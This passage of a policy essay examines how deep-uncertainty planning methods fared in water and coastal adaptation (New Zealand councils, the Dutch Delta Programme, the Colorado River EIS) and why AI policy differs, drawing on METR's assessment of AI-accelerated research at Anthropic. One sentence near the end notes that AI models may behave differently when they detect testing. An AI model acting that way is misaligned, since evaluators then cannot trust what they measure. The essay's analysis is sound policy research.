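On the Kāpiti Coast, one district council was in charge from the start. It commissioned an advisory panel in 2019 after court mediation (Kāpiti Coast District Council, *Coastal adaptation recommendations report received by Council*, 2024). The panel worked through the full pathways process with technical advisers and residents. Officials then asked councillors to receive the panel's report and confirm that the project was complete (Kāpiti Coast District Council staff paper, 2024). The council received the report on 20 June, and the panel was due to dissolve at the end of the month.

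Receiving a report does not commit a council to act on it. Kāpiti's council could still adopt the recommendations, but five years of work had ended without a decision on any pathway.

Kaipara District in New Zealand had started an adaptive pathways pilot at Ruawai, a community facing floods and a rising sea. Its councillors voted not to approve the areas the pilot had marked out or the adaptation approaches it proposed, and they asked the chief executive how much of the budget was left (reported in Scoop's *Motion Upheld Regarding Ruawai Adaptive Pathways Pilot Programme*). This work may be especially hard for small councils. Lawrence and Haasnoot (2016), in *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning*, noted that the approach had been used in practice mainly for large infrastructure projects and national plans.

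Along the Hutt River, also in New Zealand, the pathways analysis showed that the authorities could stage their decisions over time, but residents did not want to wait. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, report that citizens asked for an early retreat from the river because the money was available now and might not be later, and because they thought it unfair to leave the affected households in limbo. An option to act later is worth much less to people who doubt that anyone will pay for it.

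### The Dutch put the money and the duty into law

The Netherlands has tried to remove that doubt. The Delta Act provides for a national Delta Programme on flood protection and fresh water, a Delta Fund to pay for it, and a Delta Commissioner to coordinate the work and propose each year's programme. Haasnoot and colleagues cite the programme's long-term funding, legal backing, and plan to evaluate progress every six years as an example of what helps agencies carry out adaptive plans.

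The method also solved a problem that Dutch planners already had. Whenever scientists issued new climate scenarios, officials had to revise regulations and update their plans. Planners wanted plans that depended less on the latest scenarios, so they began asking how much change each measure could withstand. As on the Thames, a new projection then changes the dates but leaves most of the plan intact. The Bureau of Reclamation had a similar motive, since it couldn't defend any single percentage for the risk to Lake Powell. Having a practical problem like these to solve may encourage uptake as much as anything in the table.

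There is some evidence that the analysis changed Dutch thinking. While writing storylines for the programme, participants noticed that they had been assuming a preference about how far to widen riverbeds and how far to raise levees. They sorted the actions needed soon from those that would keep later choices open, and concluded that they had more options than they had thought.

But the storylines include no example of a dike or channel that the Dutch would otherwise have built differently. Before anyone drew an adaptive pathway, the Netherlands was already building flood defences to last a century or more. Its laws may explain why the method took hold, or its long experience of planning for floods may have led to both the laws and the method.

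Dutch planners also had trouble with thresholds, because people disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Planners can get around this by agreeing on the order of the measures first and leaving the thresholds vague. This makes a plan easier to approve, but it leaves a trigger that officials can argue about later.

### How often the analysis reaches a decision

Literature reviews suggest that most studies end well before anyone makes a decision. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich screened 2,053 search results and kept 37 infrastructure cases, 28 of them about water. In about 80 per cent of the 37, researchers were demonstrating a method or exploring a problem. The other seven or so were implemented or developed for a designated decision-maker.

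None of the 37 considered how an agency's own aims and culture might limit the options it would accept. Only 3 per cent of the documents dealt with policy uncertainty, the kind that did most to end Mid-Barataria. The review also found that analysts mostly applied the methods for decision-makers, who rarely did so themselves.

The 238 papers on adaptive pathways that Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed are similarly far from practice. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders, though that does not guarantee a plan was adopted. Only 18 papers named indicators to monitor, and 13 set trigger values. Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that few pathways anywhere have been fully implemented. They attribute this to planning systems designed for fixed plans, decision-makers' reluctance to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits during short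 political terms.

The same review cites a survey by Lin and colleagues (2017) of 13 pathways projects in Australia, which is closer to practitioners' experience. Many of the councils had adopted the approach in their decision-making. One of the main challenges was a lack of clarity about who was responsible and what the legal and financial consequences would be, which also held up Hawke's Bay. The review also cites a 2023 assessment of 61 coastal regions by Magnan and colleagues, which found something like a pathways study in only eight, mostly in rich countries.

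Courts can obstruct even an agency that wants to adapt. Tariq and colleagues (2017) found that US law allows adaptive water plans, but that judges had rejected some for being too vague about how the agency would meet its legal obligations. The Colorado framework may be open to the same objection because it leaves most of its rules to guidelines that the Department will write every two years.

All these reviews count publications better than they measure influence. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not check whether the demonstrations later affected anyone's decisions, and they searched only in English, so they may have missed some Dutch successes. Reviews can also miss uses that were never published, since an agency that uses a stress test to choose a pumping station has little reason to write an article about it.

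### Whether the methods change minds

Even a well-funded agency with a deadline may ignore an analysis that its managers find unconvincing. RAND studied this in workshops with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which then served about 800,000 people in Southern California. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) presents the survey results.

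The participants included the agency's managers and technical staff, local elected officials and members of the community. The first three workshops compared RDM with traditional scenarios and with probabilistic forecasts. Lempert gives the ratings for two of the three approaches:

| Statement | RDM with scenario discovery | Traditional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results usable in planning | Agree strongly | Agree somewhat |
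| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Disagree strongly | Agree somewhat |

RDM did better on usefulness and much worse on clarity. It only tied on showing people how to improve a plan, which is disappointing for a method meant mainly to find and fix a plan's weaknesses. The difficulty of explaining RDM partly accounts for the time the Bureau of Reclamation later spent on webinars and a public website.

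In the fourth workshop, RAND presented results from 200 futures. The agency's existing 20-year plan had costs above $3.75 billion in 120 of them. Letting managers monitor supplies and update the plan every few years cut that number to 30. Afterwards, 35 per cent of participants thought the consequences of a bad change in climate were more serious than they had thought before the workshop, 40 per cent thought bad outcomes were more likely, and 75 per cent were more confident in the agency's ability to plan for and manage the effects.

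Support for early spending on water efficiency also increased, so managers do not seem to have taken their greater confidence as permission to relax. Lempert says the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency. This is some of the most direct evidence available that the methods can change people's decisions.

The evidence is still thin. RAND developed the method, ran the workshops and designed the questions. The fourth workshop compared different ways of presenting RDM, so it can't show whether a conventional study would have shifted opinion as much. Lempert's slides don't give the number of participants. If there were 20, 35 per cent is seven people, and the true share among similar managers could plausibly be from about 18 to 57 per cent.

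In a later test, Carstens and colleagues (2019) ran workshops that took participants through a simplified version of adaptive pathways for sea-level rise. Haasnoot and colleagues report that the workshops encouraged participants to think about vulnerabilities and produced new ideas, but that participants then used their better understanding of uncertainty to justify static solutions rather than an adaptive plan. The participants believed that the law constrained them, had little experience of pathways, and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.

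### Who writes the record

Many of the people who have written about these cases also helped to run them. Judy Lawrence, for example, helped to write New Zealand's 2017 guidance, belonged to the research project that brought pathways to Hawke's Bay, and is an author of the review by Haasnoot and colleagues. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the conclusion that few pathways have been fully implemented is hardly flattering to the method. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation*, *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025)

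, which reviews ten years of practice in New Zealand, is similarly frank that early action on climate risks remains "elusive".

The bigger problem is which cases get written up at all. Suppose agencies commission 100 studies and 20 of them change a decision. If researchers publish 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the rest, the literature will contain 16 successes and 16 failures. A reader would conclude that the methods work half the time, when they actually work one time in five. The Kāpiti and Ruawai cases came to light through council papers and local news, where few reviewers of academic literature look.

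The same few agencies also keep reappearing. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning*, a collection of case studies, covers RDM at the Bureau of Reclamation, the Inland Empire agency and the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California. RAND worked with at least the first two. If these agencies were already unusually capable, the conditions they share may reflect that capability more than they explain why the agencies made good decisions.

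A better record would start with projects instead of publications. A government could list every study of this kind that its agencies commission in a given year, then check five and ten years later whether a budget or signed decision refers to it. New Zealand would be a good place to try this, because its coastal councils all work from the same national guidance but differ in how they divide duties and costs.

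## When the analysis serves to justify or postpone a decision

The legitimation charge against deep-uncertainty planning is that officials can cite a stress test to support a decision it did not affect. They may have decided first and commissioned the simulations afterwards, or kept an option off the list because it would hurt powerful people. The delay charge is that "keeping options open" gives officials a respectable reason to avoid a decision that would lose them support. Both charges are hard to prove, because honest planners also cite their analysis and sometimes wait for better evidence.

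### Arguing about science instead of values

Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that people in environmental disputes often disagree about values and interests but argue about science because it sounds neutral. Nature is complicated enough that competent scientists can give each side true and useful facts, so more research may prolong the argument.

Sarewitz draws a comparison with the 2000 US presidential election in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, and officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or more than one. If the candidates had handed the count to experts, the experts would have needed a rule for what counts as a valid vote. An unofficial recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule. The courts settled the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result without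 agreeing on the true count.

Sarewitz also thinks that calls for more research let politicians avoid explaining why they haven't acted. In 2002, the US government moved ahead with a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, although uncertainty about how the site would behave had grown. Sarewitz attributes this to one party having gained control of the decision. If officials can act while uncertainty is growing, uncertainty may not have been what stopped them before.

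DMDU partly addresses this criticism, because the parties don't have to agree on a forecast and are supposed to list what they value before the simulations start. But someone still has to turn those values into thresholds that a plan must meet, choose which plans to test and decide how to combine the results.

### Who sets the goals, the options and the score

The two basins of the Colorado River disagree about the pass mark. The 1922 compact limits how far the Upper Basin may deplete the river over any ten years. According to *The #ColoradoRiver is on a knife's edge* (Berggren 2026), the Upper Basin says it must let 75 million acre-feet (maf) through, while the Lower Basin says 82.5 maf because it includes water for Mexico. The 2012 study used 75 maf. Any future that failed at 75 would also fail at 82.5, so the study's failure rate for the Upper Basin would have been the same or higher under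 the Lower Basin's reading. Berggren, who works for the conservation group Western Resource Advocates, warned in August 2026 that the ten-year total could fall below 82.5 maf that autumn. If the total fell between 75 and 82.5 maf, the basins could agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the compact.

The list of options can favour one side too. The plans in the final environmental impact statement (EIS) included far deeper cuts downstream than in the Upper Basin. Berggren attributes this to the federal government's less clear authority to order cuts in the Upper Basin. That is a good reason not to adopt compulsory cuts there, but a weaker reason not to test them. Some alternatives in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) include measures that would need new legal authority or new agreements, so the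 Bureau could have simulated a compulsory Upper Basin cut on the same terms.

The choice of robustness measure matters most when several parties share the water. Suppose a city and a farm district are choosing between two plans for a reservoir they both use. The table shows the proportion of futures in which each party gets the water it needs under each plan.

| Plan | City | Farms | Average | Worse-off partner |
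|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An analyst who ranks the plans by their average will recommend X, and one who ranks them by the worse-off partner will recommend Y. If someone lowers the farms' goal, the farms might meet it in 75 per cent of futures under X and 80 per cent under Y. Plan X would then rank first on both measures, with an average of 85 against 75 and a worse-off partner at 75 against 70, even though the farms would get no more water than before.

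*Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways* compared several ways of defining robustness in a model of six water utilities in the Research Triangle, North Carolina. Using common definitions could seriously harm fairness between the utilities, even if no one intended it.

A plan that looks fair may also fall apart if one partner would gain by breaking it. Gold, Reed and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Pathways*, used an optimization program to search for such incentives. In simplified form, partner i's incentive to defect is

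$$D_i = \max_{a_i} R_i(a_i, a^{*}_{-i}) - R_i(a^{*})$$

Here R is the partner's own robustness, a\* is the agreed plan, and the first term is the highest robustness the partner could reach while everyone else kept to the agreement. If the city could raise its robustness under Plan Y from 70 to 90 per cent by taking extra water, D would be 20 percentage points, and the farms would have good reason to distrust the deal. Gold and colleagues also mapped how each partner's actions could make the others more vulnerable. They tested the method on an invented region, the Sedento Valley, so their results show how a robust plan can give partners a reason to leave, but not how often real partners do.

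### How repeated review defers a loss

Suppose water users take 1 million acre-feet (maf) a year more than a river supplies, and they want their reservoirs to be no lower in four years than they are today. If they cut their use by 1 maf a year immediately, they will give up 4 maf in total. If they negotiate for two years first, the reservoirs will lose 2 maf. The users will then have to cut 2 maf a year for two years, half to stop the decline and half to replace the lost water.

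The cuts total 4 million acre-feet whether the parties act now or later, so waiting seems to do no harm. A wet winter might reduce the cuts needed, and a court might assign them to someone else. Each party can therefore have a reason to ask for another review, even if all accept that the cuts are necessary.

Waiting leaves the reservoirs lower when the cuts begin, and makes the cuts larger and more sudden. In Audubon's *Joint Comment Letter on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), conservation groups argued that delay makes deeper and less predictable cuts more likely, because operators would have to keep the lakes above "deadpool", the level below which water can't flow out through the dam. They also warned that judging plans only by whether they avoid deadpool hides the harm to hydropower, fish and water deliveries that comes before the lakes fall that low.

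### Why the Colorado's guidelines last only two years

In the final EIS, the Bureau says it shortened the framework from 20 years to ten because the states hadn't agreed and the basin faced so much uncertainty. But it says two years is appropriate for the guidelines within that framework because conditions are dry and the reservoirs are low. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) combines these reasons as "hydrologic risk and lack of consensus".

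The Bureau's terms suggest that it chose a two-year interval more because the states hadn't agreed than because the river is hard to predict. The guidelines can last longer if the states reach a deal, but a deal wouldn't make the river easier to predict. The Lower Basin states had also proposed two-year guidelines in May 2026, to give everyone more time to negotiate.

Officials can also respond to a changing river without rewriting the rules. The 2007 rules, which tied water cuts to the level of Lake Mead, lasted almost twenty years. A formula can adjust for a dry year, but the states would still have to agree on who loses water when it triggers a cut.

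A planner wouldn't learn much about the river's long-term flow from two years of new data anyway. Suppose annual flows vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 4 maf, and the planner wants to know whether that average is now 11 or 13 maf. If the planner guesses 11 when the observed average is below 12, and 13 otherwise, the guess will be wrong about 36 per cent of the time after two years and 21 per cent after ten.

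The river's condition alone is a reasonable argument for short-term guidelines. With the reservoirs this low, a bad rule could do serious damage quickly, and fixed rules have already had to be supplemented with emergency measures. In spring 2026, the Department cut Lake Powell's planned release by about 1.5 maf and approved releasing up to 1 maf extra from Flaming Gorge, an upstream reservoir. Berggren cites researchers who predict that one more dry winter could use up the basin's accessible stored water. The Upper Basin states also want operations to follow the actual supply, according to The Fence Post.

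Others were more worried about the process. Berggren reports that state officials fear endless negotiations and think the short interval will make it hard to plan and finance projects. *Colorado River framework weighs major Lower Basin reductions* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the Colorado River Indian Tribes welcome the protection of priority rights but ask for more meaningful consultation. The conservation groups had asked for early action and predictable rules, which the framework provides only until the end of 2028.

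On balance, the two-year interval mostly reflects the failure to agree on cuts. Uncertainty about flow better explains the wide range of releases and cuts that the framework allows. The Department was fairly open about this, and did not blame the drought alone, as it could have done to disguise a political failure as a scientific one.

### What the final EIS lets officials do later

The Department published the draft results before it had a preferred alternative, so anyone could see how the competing plans performed before it chose one. It did not simply commission the analysis to support a plan it had already announced.

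The legitimation charge is stronger for the guidelines that come later. The Bureau says its modelling provides environmental compliance for later guidelines that stay within the framework's limits, so officials can rely on the EIS to support rules that nobody had written when the modellers ran their simulations. Testing widely is good practice under deep uncertainty, but it also gives officials legal cover for a wide range of later choices. They must still check that each set of guidelines falls within what the EIS studied, and opponents can sue.

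The Bureau also defends the preferred option by saying it performs more robustly than previous operations. That is a low standard, since the Department says the expiring rules were not robust enough. A comparison with the other new plans is more informative, and it shows that the preferred option was not the safest for Lake Powell.

The conservation groups also criticized the draft's robustness scores for giving wet futures and high starting reservoir levels the same weight as drier conditions. They considered both increasingly inconsistent with conditions in the basin. A plan with small cuts can pass easily in a wet future, so including many wet futures makes the plan look more robust. The groups asked for a five-year test with realistic starting levels and very low flows, and for more emphasis on results when recent flows average 8 to 13 maf a year. The final EIS groups its main results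 by how dry the river is, so readers can at least set the wet futures aside.

### What weaker parties gained from the analysis

The same groups called the Bureau's use of DMDU a "clear advancement" over earlier evaluations of the river's rules. They had an interest in saying so, because the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative grew out of a proposal from conservation organizations. But the alternative is also good evidence in defence of the analysis, because groups with no water rights to bargain with got a plan into the federal comparison, where it protected Lake Powell better than the Department's preferred option.

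The users of the public web tool who most clearly influenced the EIS were those whose work shaped that plan and the federal agencies that used the tool for another plan. Hundreds of other people registered, but an account doesn't show whether its owner was a tribal engineer, a state negotiator or a student.

Tribes also had some influence. The Bureau says that a group of them informed the design of a federally managed pool of conserved water in Lake Mead, which it included when it modelled the preferred option. The Department then adopted a maximum for the total conserved water in the lake but left the detailed arrangements to later guidelines, so there was no guarantee that the tribes' ideas would be carried out.

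Modeling also exposed problems with plans from powerful parties. The Bureau simulated proposals from both groups of states and then set them aside, so it is hard to see this as the strong using analysis against the weak. However, the Bureau was judging its rivals' plans with its own model, and the public would have learned more if the Bureau had compared those plans fully in the EIS.

There is some evidence that a shared model narrows disputes about facts. Even Nevada, which is suing, warns of a worst-case loss that closely matches the Bureau's modelling assumptions. The dispute is mainly about what the law allows and who should bear the loss. Sarewitz would probably count that as progress, though it hasn't produced an agreement.

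Better tools could also make the choice of measure more open. Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, tested Lake Mead policies in 500 futures and built a web application that lets people revise their choice of robustness measures after seeing the trade-offs. The Bureau funded two years of the research. A negotiator could find the measure that makes their own plan look best and then argue for it on principle, but this is easier to challenge when everyone can see the other measures.

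### How to tell waiting from stalling

A plan that waits for evidence should specify when someone must decide. The Colorado framework does this well. If the Department keeps to its schedule, it will publish draft guidelines in March 2028, take joint recommendations from the states until 1 May and issue the final version by 1 August. The framework's reservoir triggers are weaker because they require only consultation, whereas under the 2007 rules a low enough water level in Lake Mead triggered a cut of a known size.

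An agency that expects to act later should **set money aside now** for whatever would make that possible. The four Upper Basin states are still developing programmes to pay people to use less water, and Berggren's group is still asking for sustained federal funding. A city that wants to borrow for thirty years to build a water recycling plant would have to do so without knowing how much river water it will get after 2028. Louisiana does better on this test than on the test of dates. It kept the unspent money from the cancelled Mid-Barataria diversion for other restoration, but the replacement project faces a new planning process.

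If the Lower Basin states can't agree on how to share a shortage, the Secretary of the Interior will divide it according to the "Law of the River", the treaties, statutes and court decisions that govern the Colorado. The Department says in its record of decision that this term has no single, universally agreed definition. This default therefore settles who will decide, but leaves a lot of room for lawsuits over the division.

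A default works best when every party loses something under it, because a party that loses nothing can wait. The framework's default imposes cuts on the Lower Basin, while Upper Basin contributions are voluntary. Within the Lower Basin, California agreed to cuts for 2027 and 2028 that it would have avoided under the priority system as the Bureau modelled it. It may have had a larger shortage in mind, since the same model assigns California just over half of every additional cut beyond about 1.8 maf.

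## Why uncertainty about AI differs from uncertainty about rivers and seas

The Colorado River will carry the same amount of water in 2028 whether or not the states reach a deal, but the states' lawyers respond to whatever the Department of the Interior adopts, and Nevada sued within three days. Analysts built their stress tests mainly for things like river flow, which don't react to a plan, while much of what matters in AI policy does react.

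### Exogenous, strategic and reflexive uncertainty

Exogenous uncertainty is about something that doesn't react to the plan, such as next winter's snowpack in the Rockies. Strategic uncertainty is about what other parties will do to pursue their own aims. Before the Department signed its decision, nobody could be sure whether Arizona would sue, which depended partly on how much water the decision took from the state. Reflexive uncertainty arises because forecasts and plans change the behaviour they describe. If a city warns of a water shortage and residents stop watering their lawns, the shortage may never come, and the warning will look like a mistake.

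Strategic and reflexive uncertainty often overlap, but either can occur without the other. A resident who saves water after a warning is responding to a forecast but not trying to outwit anyone, and a rival can disrupt a plan without having read a forecast.

Climate researchers encountered reflexive uncertainty early. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, called reflexive human behaviour "largely intractable" for prediction and concluded that it was still unclear whether adaptation planners needed probabilities at all. Dessai and van der Sluijs (2007), in *Uncertainty and Climate Change Adaptation*, explain that future warming depends on how much people emit, and that people may emit less because of a prediction of severe warming. Any probability is therefore provisional because publishing it can change the outcome, a problem that doesn't arise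 with natural systems.

London can still plan its flood walls. Dessai and van der Sluijs note that uncertainty about emissions arguably matters only for adaptation decisions that look beyond the middle of the century. Whether an uncertainty counts as exogenous also depends on who is planning. The world's emissions may respond to climate forecasts, but they hardly respond to the height of London's flood walls, so the Environment Agency can treat sea level as exogenous. A government negotiating a global climate treaty can't, because it is trying to change the emissions.

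### When a public forecast can still come true

It might seem that nobody could ever publish a correct forecast of people who react to forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this is too pessimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their model as

$$p = R(P)$$

where P is the published forecast, p is what then happens, and R describes how people react. A forecast P\* is correct if R(P\*) = P\*. At least one such forecast exists if R has no jumps and stays within limits.

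Suppose a city will face a 20 per cent water shortage if residents save nothing, and residents cut the shortage by half a percentage point for each point in the official forecast. If the city forecasts a shortage of P per cent, the actual shortage will be R(P) = 20 − 0.5P. A forecast of 20 per cent will therefore lead to a shortage of only 10 per cent. If the city forecasts 13.3 per cent, residents will save 6.7 points and the forecast will be right.

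Now suppose that residents ignore forecasts, but the city bans lawn watering whenever the official forecast reaches 15 per cent, and the ban cuts the shortage to 5 per cent. Any forecast of 15 or more will lead to a shortage of 5, and any lower forecast will lead to a shortage of 20, so no forecast can be correct. This rule is a trigger, and it causes trouble here because it depends on a forecast that the ban can make wrong. The Colorado framework's consultation triggers also depend on forecasts.

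Reactions to a forecast can also make it come true. If depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A forecast of collapse and a forecast of calm could then each prove correct if published, so accuracy can't settle which one to publish.

Grunberg and Modigliani's result is also hard to use because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

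### How a fixed set of futures can pick the wrong plan

RDM scores every plan against the same set of futures, so regret compares a plan's cost, C(j,f), with the lowest cost that any plan has in the same future f. If a rival can see the plan and respond, the future is partly a result of the plan. Write s for the conditions that neither side controls, S for the set of those conditions, and b(j,s) for the rival's best response to plan j. The largest regret becomes

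$$\max_{s \in S}\left[\,C(j,b(j,s),s) - \min_{j'} C(j',b(j',s),s)\,\right]$$

The important change is in the second term, where the analyst has to score each alternative plan against the response it would have provoked, not the response to the plan the government chose.

This can reverse the ranking. In an invented example, a government must decide how long its AI developers must test a new model before releasing it. A rival developer abroad doesn't have to follow the rule, and can either keep a steady pace or race to overtake them. The government's losses include accidents and falling behind the rival.

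| Plan | Cost if rival is steady | Cost if rival races | Largest regret | Rival's gain if steady | Rival's gain if it races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests | 40 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Long tests | 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 8 |

An analyst who treats the rival's pace as fixed will recommend long tests, because their largest regret is 10, compared with 30 for short tests. But the last two columns show that under long tests the rival gains 8 by racing instead of 5, so it has a reason to race. Under short tests it has no such reason, because racing would gain it only 3. The government will therefore lose 70 if it chooses long tests and 40 if it chooses short ones. Long tests did well in the stress test largely because the government's loss was so small when the rival kept a steady pace, but adopting them leads the rival to race.

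The government doesn't have to be certain that the rival will respond this way. If a rival that ignores the rule is equally likely to be steady or to race, short tests are cheaper on average as long as the chance that the rival responds to the rule is above 25 per cent.

The numbers are invented, so this example is not an argument against long tests in reality. If the rival gained 4 instead of 8 by racing against long tests, it would stay steady, and long tests would cost only 10.

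### AI is speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

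METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

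Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

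Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, then

$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{experiment computing} \times \text{research labour}}$$

so a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour counted for only a third, the same change in pace would require 8 to 27 times as much of it.

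Better models therefore do more research, which produces better models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back progress, but a shortage could still do so later.

A feedback loop of this kind isn't necessarily strategic or reflexive, since melting ice sheets have feedbacks too, and modellers can simulate them. But AI policy can affect this one in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a rule that applied only when a company released a model to the public would leave the company free to use a stronger unreleased model for research. A regulator relying on public releases might also notice the acceleration late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart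 from a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

### How forecasters, investors and rivals respond

Five days after METR published its estimate, forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI systems will probably become able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027. Before the update, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress had given a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029.

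Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This condition is sensible because alarming forecasts are among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Mowshowitz responded to METR's report by urging Congress to subpoena Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already called in September for the industry to slow down.

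Investors have reason to respond in the opposite way, since a forecast of very capable AI is also a forecast of large profits. The evidence for this effect is thinner. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models. This shows that commercial success helps fund further progress, but it only suggests that forecasts of success also attract funding.

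The same estimate can therefore speed up or slow down AI research. Nobody knows the value of R in Grunberg and Modigliani's model for AI, or even whether a more dramatic forecast makes rapid progress more or less likely.

Developers also react to each other, as an example in METR's report shows. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It would have had much less reason to withhold the information if its rivals could not have used it.

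### The regulated company holds the data

The Bureau of Reclamation publishes the water level of Lake Powell, and a state that distrusted the figure could send someone to check it. For AI research, the companies that a government might want to regulate hold the equivalent measurements.

METR's published evidence relies mainly on a combined test score that Anthropic calculates for its own models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found this score rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader with only this evidence could reasonably believe the acceleration was small. METR was more confident because of the internal measures and estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted.

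The redactions also covered details of possible bottlenecks, which an outside planner would most want to see because they affect whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be good, since publishing the details could speed up the race people are worried about. But it could still share them with a government in confidence.

Anthropic's own reports are a weaker substitute. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. One problem was a survey of model use that had a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

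In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at a doubling, so the company had a stake in whether the figure reached two. That doesn't show that the stake affected the wording, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

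METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. It took no payment but acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

AI models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is testing them.

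### Where rivers and AI are more alike

Water planners also face plenty of strategic uncertainty. They mostly left it out of their simulations, but it often determined what happened. Bargaining between states decided who would lose Colorado River water in 2027, and politics stopped Louisiana's Mid-Barataria diversion. Secrecy isn't unique to AI either, as shown by the unpublished estimates of how much land the diversion would build.

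Even a levee can change the future it was designed for. Suppose 1,000 homes stand on land that floods completely once in 50 years on average, so an average of 20 homes flood each year. A levee that reduces the annual chance of flooding to 1 in 200 cuts that average to 5. But if the levee makes the land seem safe and builders add 3,000 more homes, the average returns to 20. A stress test that assumed a fixed number of homes would have shown a 75 per cent reduction.

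Many governments, however, can treat the pace of AI research as unaffected by their own choices, much as London treats the world's emissions. Suppose a small country wants to retrain workers before AI can do their jobs. It would have six years at the old pace of progress, and the programme takes four years to set up. The programme will be ready in time unless progress is more than 1.5 times as fast as before. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, the country has about 4.6 years. At 2 times, it has three years and would need a quicker programme. Because the country's choice will hardly affect AI research in California, ordinary RDM would work well here.

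Some technical questions also don't depend on anyone's strategy, such as how badly a shortage of computing power would slow research. Governments and companies can change how much computing power exists, but not how much researchers need it.

Water and AI therefore differ in degree, and the difference is largest for the governments and companies with the most influence over AI. A planner on the Colorado can learn a lot by simulating the river separately from the people who use it, but someone regulating the leading AI developers can usefully model much less without also predicting what those developers and their rivals will do.

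### Ways to model the response

A modest approach is to estimate probabilities within each scenario without assigning probabilities to the scenarios themselves. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for this, and emissions researchers have since tried it by describing a particular course of human choices and estimating the odds of different outcomes if people follow it. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is similar because it applies only if nobody slows AI down. A response that such a forecast excludes can't refute it, but the forecast doesn't estimate how likely that response is.

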